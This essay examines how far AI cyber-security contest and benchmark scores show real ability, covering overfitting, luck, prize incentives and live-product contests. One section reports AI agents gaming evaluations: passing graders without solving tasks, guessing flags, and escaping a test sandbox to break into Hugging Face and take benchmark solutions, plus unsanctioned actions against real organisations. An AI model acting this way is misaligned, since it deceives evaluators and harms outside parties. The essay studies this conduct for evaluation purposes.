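Even when the flaws are realistic and experts have read the patches, a high score may not predict how well a system will work on other software. The team may have fitted its system to the contest or been lucky. Overfitting can mean several problems, which show up differently in the data.

| What happened | Trace in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The team tuned its system on repeated scores from a hidden test | Scores on that test keep rising while scores on new tasks of the same kind stay flat | Score the system on tasks that nobody has used |
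| The team built for features that only the contest has | The system does well until somebody changes one of those features | Change the hardware, deadlines or file formats and run it again |
| The system got credit without doing the task | Passes with no real solution in the record, often bunched on a few tasks | Read the records, close the loophole and rescore |

Luck leaves no trace at all in a single result, so it needs a separate calculation.

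### Tuning to a hidden test

Most of the research on repeated feedback comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants predict the answers to a test, see their score on a public leaderboard, revise their predictions and submit again. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant could exploit this without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined list would score about 61% on the leaderboard but 50% on new questions.

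Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score again. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant who has scored 60% and submits answers worth 60.4% still sees 60%, and learns almost nothing about which answers were right. Each published improvement also raises the score that the next one must beat, so an attacker soon stops getting useful feedback. Under Kaggle's ordinary method, the error can grow with the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from ten submissions to a thousand can therefore multiply the ordinary error by ten, but it multiplies the Ladder's limit by only about 1.4.

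Real entrants seem to overfit much less than in that worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scores every submission on both a public and a private set of questions, and reveals the private scores only at the end. If entrants had tuned heavily to the public questions, their public scores should be higher than their private ones, but in most contests the two were nearly the same. One contest with 35,247 submissions showed little sign of a gap. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the differences were about one percentage point or less.

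Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the questions at random. The others had very little independent data: one had a public test of 90 examples, two had private tests of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

Later work mostly agrees. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues in favour of contests, calls the Kaggle result deeply surprising and cites a similar result for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in which models kept almost the same ranking on new pictures. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) covers automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best. About 60% of the runs showed no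 overtuning, and the rest showed some.

The clearest recent counterexample is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Companies also collected the questions that users asked. When the researchers trained a small model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a test that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the training experiment doesn't depend on whether they think the leaderboard is fair. Unlike Kaggle, the Arena had no private set of questions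 for deciding the final ranking.

### Sixty-three flaws in seventeen projects

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge had far fewer than 10,000 examples, but the teams had no chance to tune their systems on its tasks. The practice rounds used a separate set of challenges, and the teams could not interact with their systems once the scored round began. Overfitting through repeated feedback is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 2025 scores.

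The small number of flaws matters more for luck. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that on a test nobody has tuned to, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 63 examples, that error is nearly 13 times as large as with 10,000.

Even that assumes, wrongly, that the 63 flaws were independent. According to Zhang and colleagues' counts for each project, all 63 were in 17 of the 24 projects, with 12 in Wireshark, nine in the PDF library PDFBox and seven in POI. When Team Atlanta's system failed on POI, it lost its chance at all seven. If a single cause decided the outcome for every flaw in a project, the 63 flaws would provide only as much information as about ten independent ones (63 squared divided by 403, the sum of the squared counts for each project). The real figure must be between ten and 63. The Kaggle contest that used seven people's brain recordings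 had the same weakness.

Reuse is a bigger worry now than it was during the contest because the challenges are public and researchers already compare new patching agents on the same 63 flaws. A developer who repeatedly changes an agent and checks its score on these flaws can overfit to them, just as a Kaggle entrant can overfit to a test set. The set of 63 is also smaller than the smallest test set that Roelofs and colleagues flagged. A high score on these flaws in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than the same score in the original final.

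### Building for the contest

Rubeus, a finalist in 2016, had a defence that depended on the contest's hardware. Jordan Wiens, who worked on a video analysis of the match, described it in a 2017 reply to Aitel. When a rival attacked a service, Rubeus could replace it with a similar one that contained a decoy flaw. The replacement checked which kind of processor it was running on and exposed the decoy only on hardware other than the contest's. A rival that studied the replacement on other hardware would find the decoy, switch its attack to that, and stop scoring. Wiens said this happened several times, and that Rubeus earned defence points while its service was still vulnerable to the original attack.

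This was a clever trick for the match, but it is misleading as evidence of defensive skill, because the records show no further break-ins to a service that nobody had repaired. On an ordinary computer, the decoy would also have been reachable, so the same defence might have added a weakness.

Other moves mixed real skill with contest knowledge. Wiens told Aitel about two systems that fought over one service for several rounds. One exploited an overflow, the other blocked that style of attack, and the attacker rewrote its exploit to get around the block. The defender then added a filter that looked for part of the address of the secret memory page. The whole exchange took less time than very good human experts would have needed to write the first exploit. The attacker's rewrite would be impressive outside the contest too, but the last filter worked because all the systems in the match were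 trying to read the same page, which exists only in the contest.

In 2025 the organisers had good reasons for running practice rounds, which helped teams fit their systems to the format. Kim and colleagues report that the first round, on 1 April, had two challenges with 48 hours for each. The second, on 6 May, had 15, with eight hours for challenges based on a recent code change and 24 for those covering a whole project. Trail of Bits welcomed the changes in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because they would favour systems that could adapt to shifting requirements. This argument has some merit, since the time limits changed again for the scored round. But the source of the projects and the kinds of submission stayed much the same, so a team could fix every fault in its system that this format exposed and still miss faults that another format would reveal.

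The finalists' code contains many settings that make sense only under the contest's rules. Zhang and colleagues report that all seven systems submitted proofs as soon as they had them, because a repeated proof didn't reduce accuracy. Patching suspected flaws without proof was riskier, so the three systems that attempted it waited: Theori's for at least 45 minutes, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline. Choosing new settings would be a small job for a company with no deadline and no accuracy factor.

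Old test inputs are harder to replace. Before the final, five of the seven teams had collected inputs from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz so that their fuzzers could start from files that already reached deep into a program. Defenders of a well-known open-source project could do the same, but a hospital with its own private software probably couldn't, and would have to expect slower progress than the contest showed. An evaluator could measure how much slower by rerunning the system without the collected inputs, changing nothing else.

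### Getting credit without doing the task

Engineers found the clean-exit loophole in the 2015 qualifier and built their systems to exploit it. AI agents can now find such loopholes during the test, without anyone planning it.

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation records for cases where agents had obtained answers they were not supposed to have, or had satisfied the automatic grader without solving the problem. It found both. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it identified three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3, both OpenAI models. On CVE-Bench, several models passed without using the flaw that the task was about, repeatedly on the same few tasks. Attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

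NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, also cites an experiment in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. This kind of before-and-after comparison is more useful for interpreting a score than a count of suspicious actions, because it measures how much the score depended on those actions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested newer models for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), and every model sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tasks or went outside their scope. The Decoder reports rates from AISI's chart ranging from 7.8% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are probably underestimates, because an automatic monitor counted the cases and may have missed some. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.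 AISI staff read the records by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has raised a published score.

It isn't clear whether the problem gets worse as models improve. AISI saw no clear trend, but NIST cites work in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The more capable models generally cheated more.

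In the most serious known case, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on a security benchmark. For the test, OpenAI had made the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, less likely to refuse hacking requests. The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working exploit (Willison, 2026). The models escaped their restricted test environment, entered Hugging Face's live systems and took the benchmark's solutions from a database there. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

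Any ExploitGym score that the models earned with those solutions doesn't measure what ExploitGym tests. The break-in itself is much stronger evidence of offensive capability than a good score would have been, because it involved previously unknown flaws, several steps and a real company with its own defenders, a combination that neither DARPA final had. An evaluator should discard the score but count the incident separately, as evidence that models have carried out such an attack at least once.

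In another incident, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents working on a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The 2025 final closed off most of the easy routes. Kim and colleagues report that the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and what they needed to build their software. The planted flaws were also new, and people read the patches afterwards. But OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access either. Organisers of a similar contest with late-2026 models will have to treat their own network and scoring software as possible targets.

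They could also test the scorer before the contest. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built only to exploit weaknesses in how benchmarks run and score. It got 100% on six of the eight benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. Such an agent's score is a useful baseline, like the do-nothing score, and any contest where it is well above zero needs fixing before anyone competes.

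### How lucky is a winner?

Suppose that none of this happened, that all seven finalists were equally good, and that their scores differed only by normally distributed luck. The winner's expected score would still be 1.35 standard deviations above the level all seven share, and the last-place team's would be 1.35 below it.

The reason is that seven teams get seven chances at a lucky result. Any one team has about a 90.6% chance of scoring less than 1.32 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all seven score below that threshold is 0.906<sup>7</sup>, or about one half. So the luckiest team exceeds the threshold about half the time, and on average it scores 1.35 standard deviations above its true level.

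If every system in a contest with 63 planted flaws had an even chance of finding each one, a system would find 31 or 32 on average, with a standard deviation of about four if the flaws were independent. The winner would be expected to find about 37 and the last team about 26, a gap of 11 flaws between systems of identical ability. If each system found either all or none of the flaws in a project, the standard deviation would be ten and the winner's expected total about 45. Team Atlanta's system proved 43 flaws, some of them real rather than planted.

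That second assumption is extreme, and flaws that every system finds (or that none does) would reduce the spread. Team Atlanta probably did have the best system in 2025, because it also had by far the most good patches and was still scoring in the last batch. It is harder to tell how much better it was, because the variance of the final scores is the variance in skill plus the variance in luck, and we can't separate the two using the published scores from one final. The seven scores averaged 175 points. If luck played no part, Team Atlanta should expect to score about 393 again in a second final of the same kind. If luck accounted for half the variance, it should expect about 284, and if luck accounted for all of it, 175.

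Luck in these contests may not follow a bell curve, since a system can lose most of its points at once if its disk fills up. If seven equal systems each had an even chance of breaking down, the winner would almost always be one that survived, and its score would be about one standard deviation above the average. A team may also take risks to win a prize, which widens the spread of scores.

Large tests don't remove the problem when entrants' scores are close. Blum and Hardt compared the top ten submissions from the public leaderboard of the photo-quality contest on the 8,400 private examples. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth- and ninth-place submissions differed significantly from the first-place one.

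Singh and colleagues demonstrated the same thing by entering two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four models from other developers scored between them, so those models' ranks depended on which copy counted. A company that enters many versions and publishes the best can expect to gain more from luck. With 27 identical versions, the expected gain would be about two standard deviations, or about 22 points if Singh and colleagues' margins of error are 95% intervals. Meta's 27 versions were presumably not identical, so some of its gain may have come from choosing a better model.

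Rerunning the seven systems on the same tasks would show how much their scores vary between runs because of crashes, timing and the randomness in fuzzers and language models. Testing them on new flaws in the same format would also show how much their scores depended on which flaws the organisers happened to plant. If a system's score fell further on new tasks in a different format, that would suggest its builders had fitted it to the original format.

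Averaging scores over four independent finals, each with fresh tasks, would halve the standard deviation due to luck and the amount by which luck is expected to inflate the winner's score. The teams spent $359,000 in the 2025 final, so four more at that rate would cost about $1.4 million, slightly less than the difference between the second and third prizes. This estimate excludes the cost of creating new flaws and paying staff to run the finals.

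If the published results include a score for each task, a reader can use them to check for a lucky winner. The reader divides the projects at random into two halves, keeping all the flaws in a project together, then picks the winner on one half and takes its score from the other. This gives a fairer estimate than the winner's headline score because the second half played no part in the choice. Repeating this with many different divisions shows how often the same system comes first. The method doesn't correct for a crash that affected both halves, so the outages need separate treatment.

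## Work out what the prize paid for

In the 2025 final, Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173 points and won $1 million more, while Trail of Bits beat Theori by less than nine points and won $1.5 million more. Prizes that depend on rank affect what teams build, how much risk they take and whether they enter at all, so anyone who uses the scores as evidence of ability has to know what the organisers were paying for.

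### Paying for rank

Economists call this kind of contest a rank-order tournament. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) studied it as a way of paying employees. Two contestants each choose how much to invest, luck raises or lowers their output, and the one with the higher output gets the larger of two fixed prizes, regardless of the margin. Promotions can work the same way. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills have not tripled.

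Suppose two equally good teams compete for prizes of $4 million and $3 million. One more month of an engineer's time costs $15,000 and raises a team's chance of coming first by two percentage points. The gap between the prizes is $1 million, so the extra chance is worth $20,000 and the team pays for the month. Each further month helps less, and the team stops when another month would add less than 1.5 points.

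Adding $1 million to both prizes makes entering more attractive but doesn't change what the month of work is worth, because the gap between the prizes stays the same. Doubling the gap makes that month worth $40,000. With the original gap, if luck becomes twice as important, the month adds only one percentage point to the chance of winning and is worth $10,000, so the team doesn't pay for it. A sponsor whose contest depends more on luck therefore gets less effort for the same prizes. Because both teams reason alike and do the same amount of work, each still has an even chance of winning.

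Lazear and Rosen found that paying by rank can produce the same effort as paying for each unit of output, and that it makes most sense when ranking people is cheaper than measuring their output. The AI Cyber Challenge paid by rank even though its scoring already measured output. If DARPA had divided the final's $8.5 million in proportion to points, each point would have earned about $6,900, and Trail of Bits' lead over Theori would have been worth $60,000.

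In their model, contestants can't control how much luck affects the result. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hans Hvide (2002) let contestants choose their level of risk and found that rank prizes can encourage high risk and low effort. Suppose third place requires 210 points and pays $1.5 million. A team whose system reliably scores 180 wins nothing. A riskier version that scores 220 one time in four and 100 otherwise averages only 130, but its expected winnings are $375,000. The team therefore has good reason to enter the version with the lower average score.

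Curtis Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) models a contest in which firms can pay for repeated attempts at an invention, and the best invention at the deadline wins. Firms stop once they have something good enough, so the winning entry may not be the best its maker could have achieved. Too many entrants weaken everyone's incentive to keep trying, so the sponsor does better to limit the field. DARPA did something similar when it cut 42 entrants to seven and paid each of the seven $2 million before the final.

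*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) found that a single large prize produces the most total effort unless each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. In that case, several prizes can work better because they give weaker contestants something to try for. In the final, DARPA paid prizes only to the top three teams.

### What studies of real prizes found

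Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) examined the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded at annual competitions between 1839 and 1939. The prizes attracted many more entries and also seem to have improved the quality of patents at the time. Medals mattered more than money. The effect on patents was especially clear when the Society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, so it is unlikely to have arisen simply because the Society picked fields that were already advancing.

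Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) studied the effect of extra competitors in 9,661 software contests. More rivals reduced each contestant's effort but made it more likely that someone would find an exceptional solution. The second effect was stronger for problems where nobody knew which approach would work. Boudreau, Lakhani and Michael Menietti (2016) later studied 755 programming contests with randomly assigned contestants. Most people did worse against more competitors, while the most skilled did better. If this carries over to cyber contests, a large field helps show the best that anyone can do but is a poor guide to what a typical entrant can do.

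Fiona Murray and colleagues (2012) followed the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a $10 million contest for highly efficient cars, through observation, interviews and surveys. They found that real prizes were harder to specify and govern than theorists had assumed, and that the cash was only part of the incentive. The study covered one contest and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the work would have happened without the prize.

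The AI Cyber Challenge also shows that money wasn't all that mattered. Team Atlanta gave half of its $4 million prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory for further research. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that the team largely set aside coursework, other contests and research projects to compete.

### When is an unproved patch worth submitting?

Three of the finalists' systems could submit a patch for a flaw they suspected but could not prove, which the rules allowed. The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) explains that the accuracy factor was meant to cancel any points gained from inaccurate submissions and to discourage "brute-force or oracle approaches." Based on the arithmetic, the factor seems to have been too lenient to do this well.

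Suppose a system has proved one flaw, patched it and linked the two, earning about 9.4 points from three correct submissions. It now has a patch for a second, suspected flaw on the same challenge. If the patch is right, it earns between 3 and 6 points, depending on the time. If it is wrong, the system's accuracy falls, and the factor takes 6% of the challenge's points at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. Submitting raises the expected score when

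chance of being right × points gained > chance of being wrong × points lost.

| Wrong submissions so far | Accuracy after one more miss | Points that miss would cost | Chance needed if the patch is worth 3 points | Chance needed if it is worth 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.04 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.35 | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 43% | 0.41 | 11.5% | 6.4% |
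| 4 | 38% | 0.43 | 11.8% | 6.7% |

For example, a system with two wrong submissions has 9.14 points after the accuracy factor. A third wrong submission lowers its score to 8.79, while a correct patch at the last minute raises it to 12.22. The possible gain is 3.08 points and the possible loss is 0.35, so submitting a patch is worthwhile if it has about a one in ten chance of being correct.

Each further miss lowers the score by at most 0.43 points, and the required chance never rises above 12%. About the same limit applies to challenges with more flaws, as long as the correct submissions are worth as much on average. If the system hasn't scored on a challenge yet, a miss has no immediate effect, but it counts against anything the system scores there later. A patch that compiled but failed the functional tests didn't count against accuracy.

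A team that wanted points could therefore rationally submit seven useless patches for every good one, which few maintainers would tolerate. Trail of Bits understood from an interview that Theori had worked out a mathematical model and allowed up to two unproved patches for each proved one. In the example above, if a system submitted two unproved patches halfway through the time allowed, each would need only about a 3% chance of being right to be worth submitting.

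Theori's system lost 16.3 points to inaccuracy, the most of any finalist. Team Atlanta counted three correct patches that Theori's system had produced without proofs. The system waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such patches, so each was worth between 3 and 5.8 points, or 9 to 17.4 in all. If unproved patches had caused the whole penalty, submitting them would have lowered Theori's score by at most about seven points and could have raised it by about one. But duplicate patches and 21 failed proofs also reduced its accuracy, so submitting unproved patches may well have raised its score overall.

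Theori would have missed second place even if it had not guessed. Without the three patches and without any penalty, it would have scored between 210 and 218, less than Trail of Bits' 219.4. To come second, it would have had to keep those patches and avoid a little over half of the penalty, for instance by removing duplicates.

The system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had the next-largest penalty, 13.5 points, and only 14 of its 60 counted patches scored. It waited until half the time had passed before submitting unproved patches, so each could earn at most 4.5 points. Three correct ones would have roughly covered the penalty. Zhang and colleagues' figures don't separate the system's proved and unproved patches, so we can't tell whether submitting unproved ones helped. Either way, the prize money would have been the same, because the team finished 57 points behind third place and fourth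 place paid the same as seventh.

Team Atlanta's system could also submit patches without proofs, but the team turned this off after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. The low patch accuracy of Theori's system (32%) and Fuzzing Brain's (23%) therefore reflects both repair skill and a choice about risk. An evaluator could measure repair skill by rerunning the systems with patches without proofs turned off and duplicates removed.

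### How the points shaped the systems

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed that rewarding the measurable parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test results, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Much the same can happen when a team builds a system for a contest.

The 2025 contest let systems work on software without harnesses but offered no points or separate budget for doing so. One of the 23 bug-finding and repair strategies in Fuzzing Brain's system was for such software, and the other 22 were for scored tasks. Zhang and colleagues say the contest also gave teams little reason to develop open-source language models, because prompting commercial models was cheaper and more predictable. Only one team used a model it had tuned itself.

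The accuracy rule also created extra work. After the organisers decided how to treat duplicates, 42-b3yond-6ug added two components to choose which patches to submit. lkmidas writes that the team built them very close to the deadline, which was "a nightmare for testing." The rush may explain the submission bug that lost the team most of its patch points, although lkmidas wrote before the results and doesn't make that connection.

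Spending did not affect a team's score as long as the team stayed within its budget. Theori (2025) explains that its system therefore ran three language models at once on each proof and started writing patches before a proof existed, which cost more but saved time. The cost per flaw in the final reflects scoring that rewarded speed but not saving money, so a user who could wait overnight might pay less.

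The organisers foresaw some shortcuts. A system could have found many planted flaws by comparing each target with the public version of the same project, but this method would be useless for finding real flaws. The scoring guide warned that using it would probably lead to disqualification. It also ruled out models that worked as lookup tables from known projects to known flaws.

### Who enters and who stays away

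The semifinal and final together paid $22.5 million, which would be about $540,000 per team for two years of work if divided equally among 42 entrants. During the final year, 42-b3yond-6ug had about 15 members working full-time and also hired outside programmers. If each of the 15 cost $100,000, the team spent $1.5 million on them that year. The $2 million semifinal prize would cover this, but no team could count on winning that prize when it entered.

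An entrant that sees only an average chance of winning therefore needs another reason to take part. Universities have students who can turn the work into papers and degrees, and four of the seven finalists were based at universities. Security companies can gain publicity and customers. Small businesses also had a separate track, in which Trail of Bits won $1 million. That brought Trail of Bits' total to $6 million, as much as Team Atlanta won in the semifinal and final.

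To accept their prizes and compete in the final, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source, as DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal. The rule makes the results much easier to check, and it let other people use the systems. But a company whose business depended on a secret method had to disclose it in exchange for $2 million and a chance at more. An AI laboratory faced a larger obstacle because custom models also had to meet the open-source or reproducibility requirements, so it could hardly enter a valuable unreleased model.

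Other buyers don't ask for the source code of the system that found a flaw. The largest bug bounties reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, and exploit brokers, who buy working attacks and sell them mainly to governments, can pay much more. In April 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways to break into iPhones, more than the contest's first prize. Most of the real flaws found in the final would have been worth far less to a broker, since they only crashed a program or exhausted its memory. But a system that could regularly produce high-priced exploits would earn more in private use than in a contest.

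Criminals and intelligence agencies have further reasons to stay away even when the rules allow them to enter. Publishing a method helps defenders recognise an attack, and flaws found in a contest are reported to the maintainers to be fixed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part as suppliers, each donating $350,000 in credits, according to DARPA, so teams could use their public models but not the stronger ones they had not released. The contest results can't be used to estimate how far the best score falls short of what such organisations can do.

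### Prizes as a way to draw out ability

A prize can also reveal abilities that a small test team would miss. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, cite two cases in which outsiders got much higher success rates from AI systems than the first published tests had. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported a 5% success rate on buffer overflows, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% by changing the model's tools and instructions. On another benchmark, five weeks of work raised the success rate from a reported 40% to 92%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that third parties have reportedly found stronger cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment tests had. None of these results required a prize, but they show that one team's best attempt can understate what a model can do.

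*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two capture-the-flag contests that Palisade opened to AI teams in March 2025, with $7,500 in prizes, to find out whether a prize would help. The first gave teams 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in code-breaking and program analysis. Palisade used early tests of its own agent to choose a difficulty at which AI would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19.

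It is unclear how much credit the prize deserves for this result. One of the four was Palisade's own entry, Claude Code with instructions for solving such challenges, which finished one place behind the best outside team. Testers who tried an off-the-shelf tool would have learned nearly as much without a contest.

The second contest is better evidence. It had 62 challenges, and about two thirds required an agent to interact with another machine. Palisade had not designed its agents for that, and the best solved five. An outside system called CAI solved 20, four times as many as Palisade would have found solvable using only its own agents. Only two AI teams took part, however, so the difference could be due more to one well-prepared entrant than to the benefits of opening the contest to many teams.

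The price was also misleadingly low. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, so winning the whole $7,500 would have paid them $15 an hour. One individual entrant solved 19 challenges in the first contest after 17 hours of development, but with the help of existing tools. A small prize can bring in work that people have already done for other reasons, but it may not pay for much new work. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model can do something nobody has tried may have to pay specialists directly.

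Petrov and Volkov also published a record of whom they had invited, which is rare. They asked nine startups that build AI for offensive security, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most didn't reply. The researchers suspect that these firms either already had customers or could prove themselves through bug bounties. One of the two frontier AI laboratories they invited took part, as did one of three research groups. CAI came from an offensive-security startup that had contacted Palisade without a targeted invitation, and it finished first among the AI teams in both contests. One firm's results don't show how the other nine would have done, but they are a good reason not to assume that the absent firms were weak. Other organisers could publish the same record, so that readers can tell which specialists lost and which didn't compete.

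## Compare with contests on real software and against live opponents

Specialists who stay out of contests with planted flaws can enter others where they attack current phones or browsers, or where an opponent repairs the target while they attack it. The 2016 DARPA final had live opponents but did not use real software. The 2025 final did, but without live opponents.

### Breaking current products

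Pwn2Own, the best-known contest on real products, began in 2007 and is named after an early offer that anyone who broke into ("pwned") a laptop could keep it. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest and publishes the products and prizes in advance. Its *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* lists 31 targets in ten categories and more than $1 million in prizes. Teams find the flaws and write their exploits beforehand, then get a short slot on stage to take over an up-to-date copy of the product. The vendor receives the details and has 90 days to release a fix before the organiser makes the flaw public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

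To win, a team needs a working exploit that gets past the product's defences, not just a crash. A win is therefore much stronger evidence of offensive capability than a proof of vulnerability in the 2025 final.

One contest exploit was later used in a real attack. In November 2018 a researcher from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 at the first Tianfu Cup, a similar contest in Chengdu, by taking over an iPhone through its web browser. Apple released a fix about two months later, but attackers had already used the exploit against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, by infecting the phones of people who visited certain websites. Patrick Howell O'Neill (2021) reported in *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* that US officials had identified the contest exploit in the attacks and informed Apple.

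People found those flaws and wrote that exploit, so the case is not evidence of what software can do alone, though it does help in interpreting a win in this format. The attackers still needed websites to deliver the exploit, spyware to install and servers to collect the data, but a government may already have all of these. If an autonomous system won the same prize, it would have shown that it could supply the hardest missing part.

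### Why the number of wins is hard to interpret

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives the final total for the May contest as $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, up from 28 a year earlier. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that teams at the Irish edition in October earned $1,262,000 for 98 flaws. But the Irish targets included printers and smart-home devices, while Berlin concentrated on business software, so we can infer little from the difference about whether anyone became better at hacking between May and October.

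These contests can't supply a detection rate either. A team normally registers only once it has something to show, so nobody counts the teams that searched a product for months and found nothing. At Berlin, Childs recorded attempts on Safari and SharePoint that did not succeed within the time allowed, as well as withdrawn entries on the first day. Dividing wins by attempts would mainly measure how reliably prepared exploits work on stage. A product that nobody breaks may be secure, or the prize may be too small to be worth the effort.

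Luck also affects the ranking, because a random draw sets the order of attempts (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026). If two teams have independently found the same flaw, the later one has a "bug collision," meaning that the organiser or vendor already knows the flaw, and usually earns less. A capability assessment should give a collision almost as much weight as a new flaw if the team found the flaw independently, but it can't count the collision as a zero-day.

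Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 received close to 100 entries in the last 72 hours of registration, more than it could fit into three days, according to Security Point Break (2026). One rejected researcher reported a complete attack on Firefox to Mozilla instead. Others made their zero-days public, as Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) describes. The contest's 47 zero-days are therefore a lower bound on what the applicants had found.

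### How much did the AI do?

Childs told Security Point Break that the surge was "the direct result of researchers using AI tools" to find bugs and to write registration documents. Faster paperwork would raise the number of entries even if nobody found more flaws, so the surge doesn't measure how much AI helped with the hacking. But Trend Micro reports that AI assistance was the norm in Berlin at every stage from studying the target to developing the exploit, and that only a few teams worked entirely without it. Pwn2Own therefore no longer provides a clean human baseline, and it doesn't test autonomous systems.

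Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge, has since competed on real products under the name of its AI security tool, Xint. In December 2025 its team won Zeroday Cloud, a London contest on software that cloud companies depend on, with exploits for the open-source databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB. The team earned $90,000 of the $320,000 awarded. Theori credits the tool with finding the flaws, while people entered the contest and demonstrated the exploits. At Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, the Xint team came second and earned $150,000 for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10 phone that involved one bug collision.

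These are strong results for a company whose system had earlier stalled partway through the DARPA final. They show that a team with this tool can break current products, but the team's ranking doesn't show how much of the work the tool did. The result would look the same whether the tool did everything or only pointed to a suspicious function that an expert then spent three weeks turning into an exploit.

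XBOW, a start-up that builds an AI system for attacking web applications, gave more detail about how it divided work between people and the system. In June 2025 the system reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms. Nico Waisman of XBOW wrote in *The road to Top 1* (2025) that the system had found all the flaws automatically, but that the company's security staff reviewed the reports before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. People also helped turn the firms' rules into a list of permitted targets.

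Waisman's breakdown of about 1,060 submissions is more informative than the rank:

- Firms had fixed 130 of the reported flaws and accepted another 303 as valid.
- 208 reports were duplicates of flaws that somebody had already reported.
- Firms or XBOW had closed 245 as merely informative or not applicable.
- Nearly all the rest were still waiting for a decision.

About 41% of the reports had therefore led to an accepted flaw by then. This figure doesn't measure the system's accuracy, because staff had already filtered the reports and XBOW didn't say how many they had thrown out. A company that wanted to run the system without reviewers would need that number most.

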